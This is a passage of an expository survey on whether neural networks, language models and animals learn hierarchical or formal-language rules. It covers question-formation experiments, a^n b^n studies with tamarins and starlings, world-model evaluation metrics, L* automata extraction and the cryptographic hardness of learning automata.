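The results depended on centre-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when there were no statements to copy, or when every extra clause came at the end of its sentence, as in the one about the newts. When all the statements to copy were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

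So sentences that were not questions determined how a network formed questions. Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a language model needs to predict the next word. If extra clauses come only at the end, each verb is close to its subject, and the nearest words are enough. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model must connect the main verb to a subject on the other side of a clause with its own verb.

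Tense inflection gave a similar result. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did no better than chance on the test sentences. As the share rose to 50%, most learned the hierarchical rule.

Some networks never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect, but their test scores rose and fell during training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by the average change in score between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Training on a mixture of centre-embedded and other statements produced more unstable runs. The stable runs could end with either rule, and in five such mixtures they all ended with a test score of either 0% or 100%.

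A network can train stably without learning a general rule, though. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues made all the statements to copy centre-embedded and varied the number of distinct sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With between five and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably applied the hierarchical rule to new structures too.

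### Two peaks instead of one average

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to form questions, using 80 random seeds for each combination of data mixture and network depth. When the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%, the average test score jumped from near zero to about 80%. But the individual networks fell into two groups, one scoring 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. The mixture changed the odds of learning each rule but did not guarantee either. Even when all the statements to copy were centre-embedded, some networks learned the linear rule.

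The distribution of scores depended on the networks' depth. With 90% centre-embedded statements, most three-layer networks scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these networks were too small to learn either rule fully. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss on the test questions instead of accuracy.

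An average of 70% could therefore mean that every network gets 70% of the statements right, or that 70% of the networks follow the hierarchical rule and the rest follow the linear one. A few runs may not reveal the split. If 80% of networks learn the hierarchical rule, five networks will all learn it about one time in three. Fifty runs are much more informative. If the chance of learning the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded sentences were 6% or more, Qin and colleagues would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no network learn it in 50 runs.

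### Learning from ordinary text

The question experiments use artificial sentences and a vocabulary of about 75 words. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple written text, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. They tested four phenomena that linguists have cited as evidence that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate knowledge:

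- Yes/no questions, with the same two rules.
- Islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, as in the ungrammatical "who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which rules out "the boy said the girl likes himself".
- The restriction on "wanna", which rules out "who do you wanna laugh?"

Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability per word, so guessing would score 50%. For the training sets of up to 50 million words, the researchers also made versions without the sentences that directly illustrate the correct rules. The table gives the scores of transformers trained on the filtered versions of the 10- and 50-million-word sets, and on 100 million words of unfiltered text. The last column gives the scores of a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and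 was trained on the same 100 million words.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 43.4% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 73.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, since all four scores were above chance after 10 million words. The islands and binding results support this best, because the 5-gram model does much worse on them. On yes/no questions, it does better than the transformers.

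High "wanna" scores also do not show that a model has learned the restriction. The benchmark contrasts "who do you wanna laugh?" with "when do you wanna laugh?", so a model can succeed just by learning that "who" and "laugh" rarely go together in this way. At 10 million words, the 5-gram model scored 77.4%, almost the same as the transformer.

Putting the direct examples back into the training text had no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues also report that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for yes/no questions, binding and "wanna". But in their scores for yes/no questions, transformers trained on Wikipedia did better at all four sizes, with 60.4% against 51.9% at 100 million words. This would fit Qin and colleagues' finding if Wikipedia's denser syntax includes more centre-embedded sentences.

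Children improve faster than the models. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, accuracy on yes/no questions was 38% in a group aged about three to four and a half, and 80% in a group aged up to nearly six. Accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six and a half. The children did different tasks from the models, so only the general trend is comparable. A much larger model, GPT-5.4, scored above 90% in all nine subcategories of the benchmark.

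Yang and colleagues also tried three biases in small transformers trained on 10 million words. One group of models first trained on strings of several types of brackets, with each type nested separately. A second learned to attend to words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree. The third began by focusing on recent words and gradually took in more context, imitating the growth of a child's working memory.

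The tree-based bias helped with yes/no questions and binding, and bracket training combined with the memory bias helped with islands. No bias helped consistently with all four phenomena, although the tree-based bias gave the best results on broader tests of grammar.

A model might also carry a hierarchical bias from one language to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a first language, with or without sentences that favoured the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. They then continued training on English text with such sentences removed. Including the sentences in the first language raised accuracy on the main English test by 1.7 percentage points when that language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese.

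When the first language was also English, the gain was 5.5 points. But when the researchers gave the two sets of English text separate vocabularies, so that the models had to learn every word again, the transfer clearly failed. The models' knowledge of hierarchy depended heavily on the words they had learned it from.

### Why the loss may not favour the exact grammar

Even if a network can represent a rule exactly, training may not lead to it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) showed this for the language a^n b^n in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They hand-built a small LSTM that counts the letters and gives the correct probabilities for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the network with the lowest loss on held-out strings.

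The longest string in the network's training set had 21 a's. The trained network was correct on strings with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its training loss was almost identical to the perfect network's (0.358 for both). In the distribution that Lan and colleagues sampled from, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so the mistake had almost no effect on the loss.

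Another trained network had a slightly lower loss than the perfect one, 0.357, but did even worse on long strings. A finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly, so a network can reduce its training loss by fitting chance deviations in the sample.

Regularisation is meant to prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss. The two standard penalties are the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2). Both penalise the perfect network because it uses weights of 127 and more to switch parts of its memory fully on or off. Lan and colleagues found networks near the perfect one that made mistakes but scored better with either penalty.

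They then tried minimum description length, which adds the bits that describe the network to the bits that encode the data, as in the comparison of the two bracket rules. They write each weight as a fraction, so a weight with a short fraction takes few bits, even if its value is large. In their code, 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.402, or 201/500, takes 37. The total was about 3,900 bits for the perfect network and 5,900 for the best trained one. None of the nearby networks they checked had a lower total than the perfect one, though they could not search every possible network.

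Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the test to six languages, including nested brackets. They started from a perfect network, made random changes, and kept those that improved the objective. For the language with one type of bracket, minimising description length produced a network whose test loss was within 0.1% of the best possible. The loss was 7.5% above the best possible with an L1 penalty, 10.7% with L2 and 15.1% with no penalty.

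With two types of bracket, minimising description length also replaced the perfect network, in this case swapping a 579-bit network for a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2% too high. The smaller network saved 252 bits but needed about 9 more to encode the training data. With enough data, those extra bits would outnumber the 252 saved.

The description length of a network changes in jumps as its weights change, so standard training by gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Abudy and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search on very small networks. Their results concern which networks an objective favours, and do not offer a practical way to train a large model.

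### What the data and the loss reveal

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the training loss was consistent across seeds, although some networks followed the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. Someone with only the training data and the final loss can therefore rule out rules that often conflict with the data, but cannot tell which of several equally well-fitting rules a network follows.

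The composition of the training data can indicate which rule a network is more likely to have learned, but only if someone has already trained similar networks and tested them on inputs for which the rules give different outputs. For example, if a transformer trained on the question task had no centre-embedded sentences to copy, we can be fairly confident that it has not learned the hierarchical rule. The evidence for this is the 50 networks that Qin and colleagues tested, and it might not apply to a different architecture or objective.

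The way a model receives its data also matters. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models, either by updating their weights or by putting the same examples in the prompt. Under both methods, a model assigned similar probabilities to strings when it had partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as it learned more.

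Ghosh and colleagues argue against comparing such learners by their loss on correct strings. They instead check whether a model gives correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones that differ by only a few symbols. For the nested language, one of the incorrect strings could be `())(`.

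## What can tests on a learner's outputs show about its rule?

A test can distinguish two rules only on strings where they disagree. A network's answer to `())(` can therefore help us choose between the nested and equal-count rules, but its answer to `(())` can't, since both rules accept it.

A network that rejects `())(` does not follow the equal-count rule, but it may not follow the nested rule either. It might accept any string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and ends with a closing one. Testing `)(()` would distinguish this rule from the nested rule, which does not allow that string. More tests can rule out more alternatives, but no finite set of tests can rule out rules that differ from the nested rule only on untested strings. In practice, researchers list the other rules that a learner might plausibly follow and look for a string that distinguishes each one from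 the nested rule.

### What random tests guarantee

An observer with no list of rival rules can test strings at random. Suppose a network correctly labels 3,000 strings drawn independently from the same distribution. If its error rate on that distribution were 0.1% or more, the chance of no errors would be at most 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The observer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general, n tests without an error give a bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests.

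This bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the strings. In the bracket experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, the equal-count rule and the nested rule both fit all the training data. A network that follows the equal-count rule would therefore pass any number of tests drawn from the same source, even if we wanted it to learn the nested rule.

A badly chosen distribution can make a test trivial to pass. Of the million or so strings of a's and b's with 20 letters, only one belongs to a^n b^n. A machine that rejects everything would pass 3,000 random tests of this length 99.7% of the time. Drawing half of the tests from the language would expose that machine immediately. But a machine that accepts any number of a's followed by any number of b's would still pass about 97% of the time, because random strings rarely have that form. To catch it reliably, the tester has to deliberately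 include strings like `aaabb`.

### Monkeys and a^n b^n

Animal researchers have faced this problem since the early 2000s. No finite automaton can recognise a^n b^n, so an animal that had learned this language would have a kind of memory that some linguists thought only humans applied to sequences.

In *Computational Constraints on Syntactic Processing in a Nonhuman Primate*, Fitch and Hauser (2004) played strings of syllables to cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey species. One group heard `abab` and `ababab`, and the other heard `aabb` and `aaabbb`. The a's were various syllables spoken by a woman, and the b's were various syllables spoken by a man. The next day each monkey heard eight new strings, four of each pattern, and the researchers recorded whether it looked towards the loudspeaker. They assumed that an unfamiliar pattern would attract more attention.

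The monkeys accustomed to `abab` looked up for 72% of the strings that broke the pattern and 34% of those that fitted it. For the monkeys accustomed to `aabb`, the figures were 29% and 31%. Students who heard the same strings judged 93% correctly for `abab` and 85% for `aabb`. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins can learn finite-state patterns but not grammars above that level.

The test strings do not support such a specific conclusion. In `aabb` and `aaabbb`, an a never comes directly after a b, but in `abab` it does. A finite automaton that only tracks neighbouring pairs could detect this difference, so if the tamarins noticed nothing, they failed at something easier than a^n b^n.

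A learner may also notice a change in pattern without looking up. Neiworth, London and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Grammar Learning in Tamarins (Saguinus oedipus) in Varying Stimulus Contexts*, accustomed tamarins to patterns such as `aab` and then switched to `abb`. The study was an attempt to replicate a different tamarin study, which Hauser and two co-authors had retracted. The monkeys looked longer after the switch when the sounds were human syllables or musical tones, but not when they were monkey calls. A failure to react can therefore depend on the sounds as well as the pattern.

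The students' success is equally hard to interpret, since they too could have relied on neighbouring pairs. Perruchet and Rey (2005), in *Does the mastery of center-embedded linguistic structures distinguish humans from nonhuman primates?*, repeated the human experiment and found that people succeeded without using the nested structure. In later studies reviewed by Fitch and Friederici, people did reject strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's. But in one study they failed to notice when particular a's were paired with the wrong b's, which suggests that they were counting rather than matching pairs.

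### Simpler rules and the strings that expose them

The table lists some simpler rules that accept `aabb` and reject `abab`. The second column gives a string that each rule classifies differently from a^n b^n. Each letter stands for any sound of its type.

| Simpler rule: accept a string if | Revealing string | Simpler rule | a^n b^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| it begins with `aa` | `aaaa` | accepts | rejects |
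| it ends with `bb` | `bbbb` | accepts | rejects |
| it contains `aa` | `baab` | accepts | rejects |
| it changes from a to b exactly once | `abba` | accepts | rejects |
| no a comes after a b | `aaabb` | accepts | rejects |
| it is `aabb` or `aaabbb` | `aaaabbbb` | rejects | accepts |

Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) tested starlings on all of these strings in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*. The a's and b's were rattles and warbles, two kinds of phrase from starling song. The birds earned food by pecking after one pattern and had to hold back after the other. Nine of 11 birds learned this, after about 30,000 trials on average, and the researchers tested four of them further.

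The four starlings correctly classified strings as long as `aaaabbbb`, and they responded differently to strings with equal and unequal numbers of a's and b's. Gentner and colleagues also tested whether the birds were listening only to the first two sounds, by comparing `aaaa` with `abba`. A bird using that shortcut would distinguish these two as well as it distinguishes `aabb` from `abab`, but on average the birds did less well. Gentner and colleagues concluded that the starlings had learned a^n b^n or something equivalent, though they conceded that a contrived finite-state rule could also explain the results.

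van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, ran a similar experiment with eight zebra finches and added a new test. The starlings had heard only rattles and warbles, so they might have learned what "rattle, rattle, warble, warble" sounds like without learning a pattern that applies to other sounds. When the finches heard the same patterns made from two new types of sound, seven of the eight had to learn the task again.

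The eighth bird transferred what it had learned, but it had not learned a^n b^n. It responded to `bbbb` in 23 of 30 trials on average, almost as often as to `aabb`, and its responses best fitted the rule "ends with `bb`". Of the three other birds that took these further tests, two seemed to listen for `aa` anywhere in the string and one for `aa` at the beginning.

These individual differences matter for the starling results because Gentner and colleagues averaged some of their key comparisons over the four birds. Suppose two birds accept anything that begins with `aa`, and two accept anything that ends with `bb`. All four accept `aabb`, but only two accept `aaaa` and only two accept `bbbb`. On average, the birds accept `aabb` more often than either of the other strings, as birds following a^n b^n would, although none of them follows that rule. van Heijningen and colleagues also point out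 that the starlings distinguished `aaaa` from `abba` better than chance. A bird that followed a^n b^n would treat these strings alike, since both break the rule.

A mixture of these two shortcuts does not explain all the results. All four birds in the example would accept `aaabb`, but the starlings treated it differently from `aabb` and `aaabbb`. This is the best evidence that the starlings compared numbers, but it is not quite complete, because Gentner and colleagues do not list `aabbb` among the strings that the starlings treated differently from `aaabbb`. Fitch and Friederici consider the question open.

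If a bird passed every test in the table, we could exclude those six rules for that bird, up to the lengths tested. We still would not know what procedure it used. Fitch and Friederici note that a learner can recognise a^n b^n by counting, by pairing each b with the most recent unpaired a, or by pairing the first b with the first a.

A response that looks nested may have a simpler cause. The review *Structured Sequence Learning* describes baboons that had learned to associate pairs of symbols, a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂. After seeing a₁ and then a₂, they usually chose b₂ and then b₁, as if closing nested brackets. But they would do the same if the symbol they had seen most recently prompted its partner first.

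### Looking beyond the next symbol

A common test for sequence models checks whether the model's most probable next symbol is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high score on this test can be very weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. A model has the right language if it allows exactly the legal next symbols after every possible beginning, but a model can come very close to this standard while ignoring the rules completely.

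Their example is a version of the game Connect-4 on a grid with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Two players drop disks into the columns until the grid is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random can make an illegal move only when some column is full, and no column is full in more than 99% of possible board positions.

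Nested brackets present the same difficulty. The next symbol may be an opening or a closing bracket whether one bracket is open or ten, so we can find out whether a model distinguishes the two situations only by testing continuations longer than one symbol. For example, `))` is legal if ten brackets are open, but not if only one is.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two measures for languages that a finite automaton can recognise. They compare the beginnings of strings by their legal continuations, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above a cut-off of 1%.

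- **Compression** concerns two beginnings that lead to the same state, such as `(` and `()(`. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction** concerns two beginnings that lead to different states, such as `(` and `((`. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the model should allow those continuations after that one only. Recall is the share of these separating continuations that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

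The random Connect-4 model scores perfectly on compression, because it treats all beginnings alike, but its recall on distinction is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training string gave a starting point, a destination and the compass directions for a route between them. Vafa and colleagues trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes under varying traffic, and random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

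The researchers then sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, to force a detour. The last column of the table shows how many routes were still valid when they did this at 10% of turns.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
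| Shortest, varying traffic | about 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The next-turn test does not distinguish the three models, but the new measures and the detours do. When just 1% of turns were detours, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model performed well until detours replaced most of its turns. Its compression score would have been 100% if the measure had covered only one turn ahead.

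A compression score is the share of pairs of beginnings that a model passes, not the share of the map it has right. A pair fails if any of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one beginning but not after the other. If errors were independent, a model that treated 97.7% of continuations consistently would still fail half the pairs, and a score of 10% would correspond to treating about 93% of continuations consistently.

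Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes to check whether its errors were just occasional slips. The map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They then reconstructed a second map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

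The two shortest-route models were also tested on route beginnings that wandered around the city, although their training routes went straight to their destinations. A model could learn which routes are shortest without learning to allow every legal turn. The low scores therefore show that the models' outputs do not follow the street map, but not that the models learned their training data badly.

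A trained model can pass these tests. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two transformers that other researchers had trained on Othello games. The model trained on random legal games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both distinction measures. The model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall. As with the Manhattan routes, more varied training data gave better results, perhaps because good players and direct routes leave most legal options unused.

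Language models available in 2024 did poorly on a version of the tests based on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 21%. It often judged a further statement to be possible after one set of clues but impossible after an equivalent set. In 2025, Yan and colleagues reported a similar problem in chemistry, where language models made inconsistent predictions about a molecule when they received it in different notations.

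High scores on both measures are good evidence that a model's outputs follow a particular automaton, for beginnings and continuations like those sampled. A failure shows which beginnings the model treats wrongly. But the observer must already know the correct automaton to choose the beginnings and mark the answers.

### How a model extrapolates from a new task

A model might follow a rule in the task it was trained on but not in other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) check for this with an "inductive bias probe", a test of how a trained model generalises when it learns something new.

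To apply the probe to nested brackets, we could randomly choose a label, 0 or 1, for each number of open brackets, and give that label to all beginnings of strings with that number open. We would fine-tune a copy of the model (train it a little further) on 100 labelled beginnings, then record its predictions for other beginnings. We would repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time. If the model relies on the number of open brackets, it should nearly always give `(((` and `()(((` the same label, and often give different labels to beginnings with different numbers of open brackets. The researchers score these two properties separately, from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

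One experiment uses almost exactly this kind of bracket language. An agent moves along a line of five positions, and each symbol means a step right, a step left or no move. If a step right is an opening bracket and a step left is a closing one, the legal sequences are the beginnings of strings nested to a depth of at most 4, with an extra symbol that changes nothing. Every model's most probable next move was always legal, but this is weak evidence because staying put is always legal. On the probe, an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.92 for telling apart those that lead to different positions, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

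Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states that have the same legal next moves. The three middle positions on the line all allow every move, so a model may treat them as one. In Othello, a model fine-tuned to draw the board often got it wrong, yet the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. In both domains, all the models were more likely to give two states the same label if they allowed the same next moves.

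In the best-known result, researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers gave a simpler predictor the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

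The predictor received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them, so the comparison may be unfair. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, which makes it very hard to infer from the positions. The researchers partly addressed this by training another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which are much easier to infer from the bodies' motions. They also supplied some correct answers for each system they tested. The transformer still did not recover Newton's law.

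The Othello scores are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So a low score alone does not show that a model has learned nothing about the board. However, the scores correlated strongly with how well different models learned new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

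The probe is therefore best suited to predicting whether a model will use a rule when it adapts to related tasks. A model may do poorly even if it has the relevant information, because 100 examples may be too few for fine-tuning to use it. A poor result also does not identify the rule the model uses instead. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only a rule that someone has already proposed.

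## Can a network's language be recovered by asking it questions?

Query learning builds a rule from a network's outputs, whereas testing a network against a rule requires the observer to think of the rule first. Query learning relies on the observer being able to query any string, which a learner reading a text cannot do.

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns regular languages from two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a guessed automaton is exactly right, and the answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

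### L* on strings with an odd number of 1s

Suppose a network labels strings of 0s and 1s, and accepts those with an odd number of 1s. L* looks for beginnings of strings that must lead to different states. In the version that Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, describe, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the empty beginning as the only state. The network rejects the empty string.
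2. Add each symbol to it. The network rejects `0`, so `0` leads back to the same state for now. It accepts `1`, so `1` must be a new state.
3. Add each symbol to the new state. The network accepts `10`, which therefore stays in the state of `1`, and rejects `11`, which goes back to the state of the empty beginning.

| Beginning | Does the network accept it? | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | even |
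| `0` | no | even |
| `1` | yes | odd |
| `10` | yes | odd |
| `11` | no | even |

Every symbol now leads from each known state to a known state, so the table describes an automaton. It is the two-state automaton that the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives for this language, and L* found it with five membership queries. The answer to the equivalence query is "yes".

But a network that accepts only strings with exactly one 1 would have given the same five answers. For that network, the equivalence query produces a counterexample such as `111`, which the guess accepts and the network rejects.

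L* then looks for the point where the guess goes wrong. The guess puts `11` and the empty string in the same state, but adding `1` to each gives different results, since the network rejects `111` and accepts `1`. L* therefore gives `11` its own state and adds the continuation `1` to the table as a new column.

| Beginning | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted with `1` added? | Number of 1s so far |
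|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | yes | none |
| `0` | no | yes | none |
| `1` | yes | no | one |
| `10` | yes | no | one |
| `11` | no | no | more than one |
| `110` | no | no | more than one |
| `111` | no | no | more than one |

The new automaton has three states and is correct. In general, L* adds a state only when each existing state can be separated from it by some continuation, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem its automaton never has more states than the smallest one for the language. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so if the smallest automaton has n states, L* needs fewer than n counterexamples.

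### Nobody can answer the equivalence queries

Running a network on a string answers a membership query, but there is no way to confirm that a guessed automaton matches the network on every string. L* also needs that confirmation, so applying it to networks requires a substitute.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a way to look for counterexamples to L*'s guess by examining a recurrent network's internal state. The algorithm divides the network's possible memory contents into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a rough automaton to compare with the guess. If the two disagree about a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the guess is wrong, L* gets the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the algorithm splits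 them. If the two automata agree, the algorithm accepts the guess, although the network might still differ from both.

Random testing is a simpler substitute and needs no access to the network's internals. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, used it to run L* on Qwen3 language models prompted for a number in scientific notation. Half of the test strings were random sequences of the 13 permitted symbols, and half were correctly formatted numbers. They wanted 99.9% confidence that the guess was wrong on fewer than 0.1% of such strings, which requires the guess and the model to agree on about 6,900 tests in a row. As with any random test, the guarantee covers only strings generated the same way.

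Without equivalence queries, the task can be hopeless. Suppose a network accepts a string if and only if it ends in a secret sequence of 40 bits. An automaton for this language needs only 41 states, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, and each rejection rules out just one of them. After a million queries, the observer will almost certainly have seen only rejections.

### What the permitted next symbols reveal

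A language model provides more information than a yes or no answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues study a learner that receives only correct strings, but with labels on every beginning of each string. One label shows whether the beginning is itself a complete string of the language. The others show, for each symbol, whether it can come next in some string of the language. Charikar and colleagues attach a colour to each beginning, which compresses the same labels into a single number.

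An observer can get these labels from a language model's probabilities. A symbol is permitted if its probability passes the cut-off for the truncated support, and a beginning is complete if the end symbol's probability passes. With two symbols in the alphabet, a string of length 30 has 93 labels.

Bhattamishra and colleagues use two languages to show why the labels matter. One contains every string of 0s and 1s, and the other contains only the strings with no 0s. If the target is the smaller language, examples such as `111` never contradict the larger one. Marking which beginnings of an example are themselves in the language does not help, because `1` and `11` belong to both languages. But 0 is never permitted in the smaller language, and a single label marking it as not permitted rules out the larger one. Although the label is attached to a correct string, it gives negative information about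 infinitely many others.

The same holds for any two regular languages, as long as the target is not empty. The proof is similar to the one for colours, and shows that for any wrong guess, some correct string has labels that contradict it.

A finite set of labelled strings can therefore rule out every wrong automaton with up to n states. Identification in the limit was already possible without labels, because a fixed alphabet allows only finitely many such automata, but with labels the learner no longer has to start with the smallest language.

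For some languages, the labels also greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If a network accepts only one string of 40 bits, its labels reveal the string one bit at a time, and 41 queries are enough. The labels do not help find the secret ending, because any beginning can be extended to a string that ends correctly, so both symbols are always permitted. A labelled query of 1,000 symbols rules out at most 961 possible endings, and a million such queries rule out less than 0.1% of them.

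### Having enough information is not enough

A learner may have all the information it needs and still take too long to use it. The usual standard for efficient learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It requires the learner to reach any chosen error rate with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

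Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1994 that learning automata from random labelled strings, by this standard, is at least as hard as breaking RSA encryption or factoring certain large numbers. Anyone can encrypt random messages with a public key, and so produce endless examples of encrypted messages paired with their originals. Automata of moderate size can compute part of the original from a suitably expanded form of the encrypted message. An efficient learner for those automata could therefore learn to decrypt.

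Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the next-symbol labels do not remove this obstacle. From any language whose strings all have length N, they build a new language of strings one symbol longer. It contains a string if the first N symbols are in the old language or the last symbol is 1. For example, let the old language contain the four-bit strings whose first and third bits are 1, so it contains `1010` but not `0110`. Both `10101` and `01101` are in the new language. Their labels are identical until the fourth symbol, after which 0 is permitted for the first string but not for the second.

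Every other label is the same for all strings of this length, so it carries no information. The remaining label is the answer to the original problem, so a learner that could predict it efficiently could also solve that problem. This applies to any efficient learner, including a neural network trained on the labels, because the proof does not require the learner to output an automaton.

The result assumes that no ordinary computer can break RSA or factor the relevant numbers in polynomial time. (A large quantum computer could do both.) That assumption appears to stand in early December 2026, but it looks less secure than it did. Google published a new factoring algorithm in late November, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered theoretically important but useless for breaking encryption, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos*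 (2026). The quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced on 30 November applies to a different family of problems, based on lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) mentions rumours of more immediate dangers but has no specific information about them.

Official statements since then have been vague. US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance still suggests RSA with longer keys as a stopgap. The next day, a British official called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, who said AI companies had briefed him, made the most alarming comment. *Digital security*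 (Gongora) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA is affected.

The theorem would still hold if an attack only made today's keys too short. A polynomial-time attack would remove this argument that automata are hard to learn, but would not by itself provide an efficient way to learn them. The result about secret endings holds either way, because it comes from counting possibilities and requires no assumptions about encryption.

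Worst-case hardness also doesn't rule out learning typical automata. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) considers automata whose transitions are chosen at random. The learner sees random words of a fixed length, each labelled "accept" or "reject", and has to predict the labels of new words of that length. Cheng gives an algorithm that does this in polynomial time for all but a vanishing share of random transition tables.

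This result doesn't conflict with Kearns and Valiant's, because their automata are specially constructed. The algorithm also isn't practical yet. In one version, the number of examples in the first batch alone grows roughly as n^573,722, where n is the number of states. There is also no particular reason to expect a trained network to resemble a random automaton.

### Asking the model to finish a string

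Bhattamishra and colleagues get around both obstacles by using something else that language models can do, which is to complete a string that someone else has begun. Their extension of L* first samples a set of strings from the model, with labels. It then builds an automaton from membership queries as before, and checks the automaton's labels against the sample. Any disagreement leads to a counterexample:

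- If the two disagree about whether a beginning is complete, that beginning is the counterexample.
- If the automaton permits a next symbol that the model forbids, the algorithm follows the automaton from there to an accepting state. The automaton accepts the resulting string and the model does not.
- If the model permits a next symbol that the automaton forbids, the algorithm asks the model to continue from that symbol. The model accepts the resulting string and the automaton does not.

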